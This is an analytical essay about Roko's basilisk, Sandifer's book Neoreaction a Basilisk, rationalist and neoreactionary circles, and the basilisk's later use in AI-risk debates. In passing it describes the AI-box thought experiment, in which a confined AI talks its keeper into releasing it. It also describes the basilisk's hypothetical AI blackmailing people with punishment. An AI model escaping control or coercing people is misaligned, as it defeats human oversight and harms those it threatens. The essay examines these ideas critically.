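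This is biographical conjecture, as Sandifer partly acknowledges with the phrase "the overwhelming sense he gives". Land left Warwick in the late 1990s and wrote about Gnon more than a decade later, so the name may owe more to the politics of his new audience than to his breakdown. Sandifer also thinks that Land found the terrible end he was looking for and then declined it. One commenter doubted this, arguing that Land still wants capitalism to consume humanity and merely expects neoreaction to bring that about sooner than philosophy seminars would.

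Sandifer therefore makes the points about Marxism and Gnon herself, but in the excerpt that contains them she calls neither one a basilisk. Treating all three as basilisks is a fair inference from the title and the general pattern, though it hides large differences. Yudkowsky saw the dangerous argument and tried to suppress it, while Land named his and wrote essays about it. The image fits Moldbug less well, because a basilisk harms only people who look at it and, by Sandifer's account, he barely looks at Marx.

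The basilisk mostly serves to organize the book's material. It doesn't explain why these three systems in particular have consequences their authors would hate, because almost any ambitious theory does. Philosophers routinely attack theories by looking for such consequences. The historical links between the men are more ordinary. Moldbug used to comment on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky got his start, and Thiel backed them both. Sandifer herself says the fundamental connection among the three is a "technophilic cyberpunk aesthetic", which is a matter of taste.

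The basilisk image is more useful when Sandifer applies it to people's reactions. In Eruditorum Press' *Basilisk a Reaction*, a roundup of early responses, she reported that Yudkowsky had told everyone to stop talking about her book and had referred to it only as "CENSORED". She called him "very consistent in his reaction to basilisks" and added that she was sure it would work just as well. Her joke implies a testable claim, that trying to silence a frightening idea spreads it. The 2010 ban supports this, but one famous case can't show how often suppression succeeds, since nobody hears about the successes.

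### From timeless decision theory to Turing

Late in the essay, the passage on timeless decision theory and dual consciousness turns into one about prediction. In the fifth excerpt on Eruditorum Press, Sandifer writes that dually conscious people endlessly predict how an observer will respond and adjust what they do to influence the response. An AI would use the same tools to recreate Yudkowsky as a simulation, she says, or to get out of the box. (The box is the subject of another of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, in which a confined AI tries to talk its keeper into releasing it.)

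She traces all this to Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", and calls the common interpretation of it "a complete misreading". People usually take from the paper the Turing test, which a machine passes if it convinces someone in a typed conversation that it is human.

The game Turing first describes is stranger than the familiar test. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's written questions, and the interrogator has to decide which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asks what will happen when a machine takes the man's place. To play well, the man must predict how a woman would answer and what the interrogator expects a woman to say. He is performing an identity for an observer, much as Fanon said black people had to do for white people, though for the man it is only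 a game. Even so, "complete" goes too far, because later in the paper Turing gives the woman's part to a man, and the question becomes whether a computer can pass for a human being.

The move to prediction sets up the end of the essay. Artur Nowrot writes in a Goodreads review that the book's second half builds towards Sandifer's own proposals, which stress "the radical potential of empathy". Working out what is going on in someone else's mind is a large part of empathy, so the skill that makes Roko's AI frightening could also help people understand one another.

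Sandifer partly prepares for this just before she introduces Fanon. She argues that white nationalists live in terror of invasion, and that this is their weak point. She answers it with a "right to be invaded" and proposes imagining "post-invasion identities". (She also claims that European culture is unique in never having been taken over by another. Commenters countered with the Mongols in Russia and the Moors in Spain.) A basilisk is also an invasion, by a thought, and the ending seems to reverse the title's image by making it desirable to let a foreign mind in.

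But predicting someone does not require sympathy for them. The man in Turing's game predicts the interrogator in order to deceive, and a blackmailer needs a good idea of what the victim fears. To get from prediction to empathy, Sandifer needs a further reason why understanding a mind from the inside would make anyone treat it better.

### The basilisk as neoreactionary myth

In his master's thesis in communication at Baylor University, Zoda also links the basilisk to neoreaction, but he goes further and calls it "a driving force behind neoreaction". His main concept is "hyperstition", a word Land coined in the 1990s for a fiction that makes itself real. Zoda argues that the basilisk works this way because knowing about an imagined future changes a person's place in it, and so affects what the person does now. In support, he quotes Sandifer's book, which says that visions of an AI heaven and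 an AI hell "reach backwards to the present". He also cites Ana Teixeira Pinto, who reads the basilisk as a parable of the digital economy, in which whoever fails to serve the machine sinks into an underclass. Zoda considers it "largely irrelevant" whether anyone could build such an AI.

Sandifer's parallel is about how ideas relate to the people who have them, but Zoda makes a causal claim. He therefore needs evidence that the basilisk led neoreactionaries to do something, and he offers little. He shows that the two groups overlapped. Michael Anissimov, for example, was media director at Yudkowsky's institute before he founded a neoreactionary site called More Right. Zoda also discusses Land's 2014 horror story *Phyl-Undhu*, in which a character wishes "not to have thought certain things", as Roko did. But he describes the story as a parody of the affair, which suggests that Land found the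 affair funny and useful but is weak evidence that it drove him. The memes Zoda reproduces are jokes with no stated politics, and his account of the basilisk's wider fame relies on Elon Musk and the singer Grimes, who met over a pun on its name.

The order of events is also a problem. Zoda says that Anissimov's departure from the institute and his later expulsion from the neoreactionary movement set the stage for the controversy to have "seismic implications". But the controversy came first, in 2010. Anissimov left the institute in 2013 and was expelled from the movement in 2015.

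Zoda takes part of his theory from Viewpoint Magazine, which says of the basilisk that "the result is generated by its own prediction". On that account, Roko gave the future AI the idea of blackmail, because his post would be in the archives from which the AI learns. But Yudkowsky worried about victims who model the AI too closely, and a superintelligence could think of blackmail without Roko's help. The prediction could bring about the basilisk only if people built the AI because they feared it, and neither Zoda nor Viewpoint Magazine names anyone who has done so.

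Zoda makes a stronger point when he mentions the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Yudkowsky treated the post as an idea that would spread and do harm, and the ban then spread it far beyond LessWrong. His fear was self-fulfilling in a modest way, but the result was the basilisk's fame, and neoreactionaries had very little to do with that.

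## What Sandifer said the incident showed about rationalists

Outside her book, Sandifer has given two main accounts of the 2010 affair, and they don't agree. The first is a May 2016 post on Eruditorum Press, which she wrote during the fundraising campaign in reply to people who accused her of smearing Yudkowsky. The second is *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries*, a 2022 interview with Nathan J. Robinson for the magazine Current Affairs.

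| | May 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' reaction | It "didn't actually freak out a huge number of people" | The rationalists, "broadly speaking", had "an epic meltdown-panic attack" |
| Yudkowsky's view | He "doesn't actually believe in it" | He screamed in capitals that talking about such an AI "brings it into existence" |
| Place in rationalist thought | "not a major tenet" | "entirely consistent" with the group's premises |
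| What Roko had come up with | "a great story" | Pascal's wager, reinvented by accident |

The 2016 account of the readers' reaction is much closer to the record than the 2022 account. Most of the people who answered Roko rejected his argument, and only about one in five respondents to the 2016 survey reported any anxiety over it. The 2022 account seems to generalize from a few distressed readers and one furious moderator to the whole group.

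Yudkowsky did write in capitals, but he was warning that people might give such an AI a motive to carry out its threat, not that they would bring it into existence.

The 2022 account also changes Roko's argument. In Sandifer's retelling, the AI looks back at everyone who failed to help create it and declares them evil. Roko's AI would punish only people who had known about existential risk, to make them donate more, not because it judged them evil. Without the knowledge condition, the argument is no longer a basilisk, because reading it would make nobody worse off.

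Her two remarks about rationalist thought are compatible, because a conclusion can fit a group's premises without anyone in the group adopting it. The 2022 account explains more here. Roko built his hypothetical AI from ideas that were common on LessWrong, and the argument would probably not have occurred to anyone unfamiliar with them. The interview is partly comic, and the magazine condensed it, but a reader who knew only that version would badly misjudge what most LessWrong users thought.

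### From the incident to the worldview

The 2022 account suggests an argument about rationalists in general. Their shared premises lead to the absurd belief that a future AI will torture people who don't fund it, so either a premise is false or rationalists trust their own reasoning too much. Sandifer leans towards the second explanation. She told Robinson that rationalists in effect believe themselves "infallible on a collective level", if not as individuals.

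Roko had already made the first half of this argument. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger points out that someone who asserts "if P, then Q" may be arguing against P. Roko did this when he called for a replacement for CEV. He found an absurd consequence in a theory by the forum's founder and proposed giving up a premise, which is more or less what Sandifer thinks rationalists can't do.

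The premises also don't establish that the AI would punish anyone, since they are equally consistent with an AI that never does. Roko had to add the claim that the AI would gain by punishing people, and most commenters attacked that claim. Their replies are strong evidence against the idea that the group believed in the basilisk. They are weaker evidence against Sandifer's complaint about the premises, because a person can deny that the AI would punish anyone and still accept TDT, CEV and the view that a copy of a person is that person. But if the absurdity comes from Roko's added claim, it doesn't discredit those ideas, and Sandifer needs separate arguments against them.

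Someone can also think each premise is probably true without accepting the conclusion. Freethought Blogs counts at least four independent premises, and someone who thinks each of four is 60% likely should think it only 13% likely that all four are true. An overconfident person would treat each probable premise as certain. Roko doesn't seem to have done that, since he put the chance of serious harm to himself at about 1 in 500.

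Yudkowsky's defenders reply that deleting a post is not endorsing it. In a StoryGraph review of Sandifer's book, mesh_cos compares Roko to someone who speculates that an incantation will cause a nuclear explosion and then posts it online for people to check. A moderator could remove that post without believing in incantations. According to mesh_cos, the book quotes Yudkowsky's later explanation but leaves out the parts where he makes this point. If so, the omission is serious, and also odd, since Sandifer's 2016 post says plainly that he didn't believe in the basilisk.

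Still, a moderator who thought the post had no chance of harming anyone would be unlikely to shout about it. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that he wasn't sure whether he knew enough to be at risk. The deletion is therefore decent evidence that he, the person whose judgement the community most admired, gave a lot of weight to a remote and unproved danger. His reaction gives a critic of rationalist habits of thought better material than Roko's post does.

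Bensinger also objects that the post is weak evidence about the forum, because anyone with a few points of karma (votes from other users) could publish there. That is right, although Roko was a respected regular. Any forum with thousands of posts will contain some absurd ones. Sandifer doesn't compare LessWrong with other forums, which she would have to do to show that rationalists were unusually prone to absurdity.

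A LessWrong member has offered an explanation that supports a milder version of her view. In the thread *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022), the member wrote that the community "has a virtue of taking weird ideas seriously", and that Roko's idea became more horrifying the more seriously anyone took it. A community with this habit will probably frighten itself more often than most, but it may also notice some true things that sound strange at first, so the habit isn't obviously a fault.

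### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that a person who is unsure whether God exists should bet that he does. A believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses only some finite pleasures if he doesn't. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite prize, is infinite, so believing is the better bet however unlikely God may be. In the interview, Robinson gives the popular version, in which people should believe in order to avoid God's punishment.

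Sandifer was not the first to compare the basilisk to Pascal's wager. RationalWiki's editors had done so by 2015, though by 2021 they wrote, more cautiously, only that it "resembles" the wager. Bensinger attributed the comparison partly to a temptation to equate weird ideas with the nearest religious trope.

Roko's Basilisk does resemble Pascal's Wager. In both, a person makes a sacrifice now to avoid a terrible fate at the hands of a being that may not exist. Both also face the objection that some other god might punish people who believe in order to win a bet, and some other AI might punish people who gave in to threats. Unless one of these beings is more likely than its opposite, the threats cancel out.

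But the differences from Pascal's Wager matter more to Sandifer's argument. Roko's AI will exist only if people build it, so nobody is punished if everyone refuses, whereas the existence of Pascal's God doesn't depend on what people bet. Belief protects Pascal's gambler, but Roko's readers were safe until they understood the argument. Roko also needed an unusual decision theory to explain why the AI would punish anyone after people's money could no longer help it, while Pascal could take God's judgement from Christian doctrine. Finally, Pascal wanted people to take the bet, while Roko wanted the designers to change the AI.

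The stakes may differ too. Sandifer speaks of torture "for all eternity", but *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes a passage from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You* that describes "billions of subjective years", which is appalling but finite. With a finite punishment, the size of the probability matters, as it doesn't in Pascal's wager. If paying costs *c* and the punishment is as bad as losing *L*, paying is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of punishment by more than *c*/*L*.

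In the same blog post, the writer also asks why anybody should be terrified that a character in a computer simulation will suffer under their name. The writer apparently doesn't notice that this question weakens the religious comparison. Sinners in hell suffer in person, while Roko's victims suffer only if a copy of them counts as them, which many people deny. Yet the writer goes on to call the basilisk a vengeful God casting people into hell, "nothing more, nothing less".

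Sandifer's claim that the rationalists invented the wager by accident is also doubtful. Yudkowsky had published an essay, "Pascal's Mugging", in 2007 about how a tiny probability of an enormous harm can dominate a calculation. His readers knew the wager and argued about what was wrong with it. Her comparison applies best to readers who were frightened only by the size of the punishment, as some may have been.

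### The link with neoreaction

In her 2016 post on Eruditorum Press, Sandifer stated "with absolute explicitness" that Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary, and added that he had been actively hostile to the movement's worst beliefs. But she said the group of people around him overlapped with neoreaction "somewhat heavily".

Her evidence began with Moldbug's comments on Overcoming Bias and Thiel's backing of both men. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* confirms that Moldbug was a "prolific commenter" there before he started his own blog in 2007. Scott Alexander, a blogger strongly influenced by Yudkowsky, wrote both a sympathetic summary of neoreaction and one of its best-known refutations. Land then put a character called Alex Scott into *Phyl-Undhu* and had him voice one of Alexander's theories. Finally, Sandifer cited people who had been active on LessWrong and said a significant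 part of the community was openly neoreactionary and a larger part was willing to listen.

The last item matters most because it is about what people believed, but it is also the hardest to check because she gave no names or numbers. The other items show who read or funded whom. Moldbug's comments on Overcoming Bias came before LessWrong existed. The Thiel money that The Bulwark mentions was seed funding for Moldbug's software company, and a shared investor is better evidence of the investor's tastes than of agreement between the people he funds.

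Alexander's case shows how a critic can go wrong by counting contacts. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, he recalls that he looked into the movement, "decided it was bad" and wrote a 30,000-word rebuttal. Both its supporters and its enemies concluded that he must like it, because he was engaging with it. He is defending himself, but a refutation does create as much contact as an endorsement, so a critic can't tell them apart by contact alone. He also concedes that neoreaction contained a few interesting ideas and attracted some decent people who hadn't come across them elsewhere. This fits Sandifer's more modest claim that many rationalists were willing to listen.

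None of this evidence involves the basilisk or depends on Roko's post. *In its house at R'lyeh, dead AI waits Deep Dreaming* (2018) is a MetaFilter discussion of an article on the same themes. One reader there liked the explanation of the basilisk but couldn't see what connected it to neoreaction. Another called the article a précis of Sandifer's book.

Sandifer argued in 2016 that putting people in the same book doesn't equate them. She wrote that the book also discusses Fanon and Miéville, and that it no more implies that Yudkowsky is a neoreactionary than that Moldbug is a socialist. The title weakens this defence, because it joins neoreaction to the basilisk and mentions neither Fanon nor Miéville. One commenter, apparently the blogger whose complaint she was answering, thought the book would contribute to a false story about Yudkowsky whatever it contained.

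Readers have come away with opposite impressions of Yudkowsky. On StoryGraph, kitpower notes that he is "emphatically" not an alt-right thinker, while redbecca describes the book as a close reading of "three major neo-reactionary figures". Sandifer can't be blamed for every careless reader, and her launch announcement on Eruditorum Press mentioned Yudkowsky in a separate sentence, after the right-wingers she was making fun of. But people had reason to worry about guilt by association.

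By 2022 Sandifer had dropped her careful disclaimer. In the interview with Robinson, she described a single network of "increasingly powerful" people, backed by Thiel's money, and placed both Moldbug and Yudkowsky in it. She also said that Elon Musk takes the basilisk far more seriously than it deserves. Her only evidence for this was the pun over which he met Grimes, and people make puns about many things they don't take seriously.

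### David Gerard and the reviewers

Sandifer has been open about David Gerard's double role as her editor and the main author of RationalWiki's article on the basilisk, which she recommended to her readers in 2016 as one of the best pages on that site. In 2022 she added that Gerard was the one who had preserved the deleted discussion on RationalWiki, and said "that's why anyone knows about this". (Slate's article in 2014 deserves some of the credit.)

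The arrangement had an advantage, since few people knew the material as well as Gerard did. But the person checking Sandifer's account had also written much of the best-known version of the story, on a site she called largely hostile to Yudkowsky. An editor in that position is unlikely to question the framing. Still, Gerard's RationalWiki article can't be blamed for the exaggerations of 2022, because it states that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocates the basilisk, and attributes serious belief in it only to "some people".

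Sandifer joked about Yudkowsky's request that people stop discussing the book, but her own 2016 post suggests a simple motive for it. She says there that he raised the worry about being linked to neoreaction when news of the book first got around. Expecting the book to associate him with fascists would be reason enough to want less talk about it, without any theory of dangerous ideas.

Sandifer had offered free review copies of *Neoreaction a Basilisk* to rationalists and neoreactionaries who wanted to "trash" the book, and most of the early responses in her roundup on Eruditorum Press came from rationalists. The Tumblr user nostalgebraist wrote a long series of posts with a mixed verdict, detailed enough that she strengthened some passages in her draft. Another user, psybersecurity, wrote what she called a "good bad review", which made a serious effort to understand the book and gave sensible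 reasons for disliking it. A companion post tried to turn her methods on her and called Ligotti "nothing more than pure unadulterated evil". A third user, socialjusticemunchkin, parodied her style in ten parts and left out Part 9 as a joke about a series that Moldbug never finished.

These reviews are some evidence against Sandifer's description of the rationalists as a cult, a word she used in both 2016 and 2022, because cult members don't usually write ten-part parodies of a book their leader wants them to ignore. But the reviewers are a small, self-selected group of Tumblr users, so their reviews can't settle the matter.

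Readers outside the community were mostly kinder. The blogger owlectomy, who had backed the Kickstarter campaign, found the book "thoughtful, accessible, and well-written" and agreed that rationality needs empathy and imagination. Sandifer reported in Eruditorum Press' *The Last Neoreaction a Basilisk Post You'll Have To Read* that the campaign had passed $13,000 by its last day and drawn more backers than any she had run before. On Goodreads, about 70% of some 460 ratings were four or five stars.

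Praise of this kind is weak evidence that Sandifer described the rationalists accurately. The reviewer kitpower gave the book five stars but warned that he had read none of her sources and couldn't vouch for her claims about them. A less enthusiastic reviewer, brnineworms, objected on StoryGraph that she adopts the neoreactionaries' style of performative "pwnage" and so is always on the defensive.

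### The basilisk in arguments about AI risk

Critics now use the basilisk against people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Carl Brown, who makes videos under the name Internet of Bugs, cites it against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In the passage that *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* reproduced in July 2026, he tells readers that the original post will show them "what kind of crazy underlies all this SuperAI nonsense". He admits that some of the people he is attacking reject every version of the basilisk, but thinks it still indicates what powers they believe a superintelligence would have.

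The basilisk story shows what powers Roko ascribed to an AI. An AI could be dangerous without being able to reconstruct people who lived in 2010, and the argument that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone doesn't rely on acausal blackmail or simulated torture. Brown also complains that people remember the story and let it influence their ideas about AI, even when they are told not to take it seriously. He is probably right, but that is a reason not to bring it up in a debate about something else.

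In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko responds to two Anthropic researchers who warned in September 2026 of human extinction. One put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The other, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, but Burneko observes that most people in the industry who give such warnings keep building AI. He thinks they want the public to accept the technology as inevitable and argue only about how to build it. He says the basilisk uses the same trick of getting people to treat an imagined future as fixed and adapt to it, when they could decide together not to build the AI.

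This is a fair challenge to anyone who builds a technology they believe may kill everyone, but the basilisk is a poor illustration of it. Burneko uses the popular version, in which it is wise to help create the AI, but Roko wanted people to choose a different design, so he can't have thought the future was fixed. Acting on a forecast isn't fatalism either, since a town that builds a flood wall is reacting to a flood that hasn't happened. The people who want to stop superintelligence from being developed agree with Burneko that humanity can refuse it.

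In 2022, Sandifer objected that Yudkowsky had no computer science qualifications and that his fears had nothing to do with actual AI research. RationalWiki's article included a similar remark by the investor Marc Andreessen, who said the smartest people he knew who worked on AI thought outsiders' scaremongering was lunacy. This objection is less convincing now, because the warnings that Burneko mocks came from people inside a leading AI company. He replies by calling their models "Autocorrect", which was a poor description of them by 2026.
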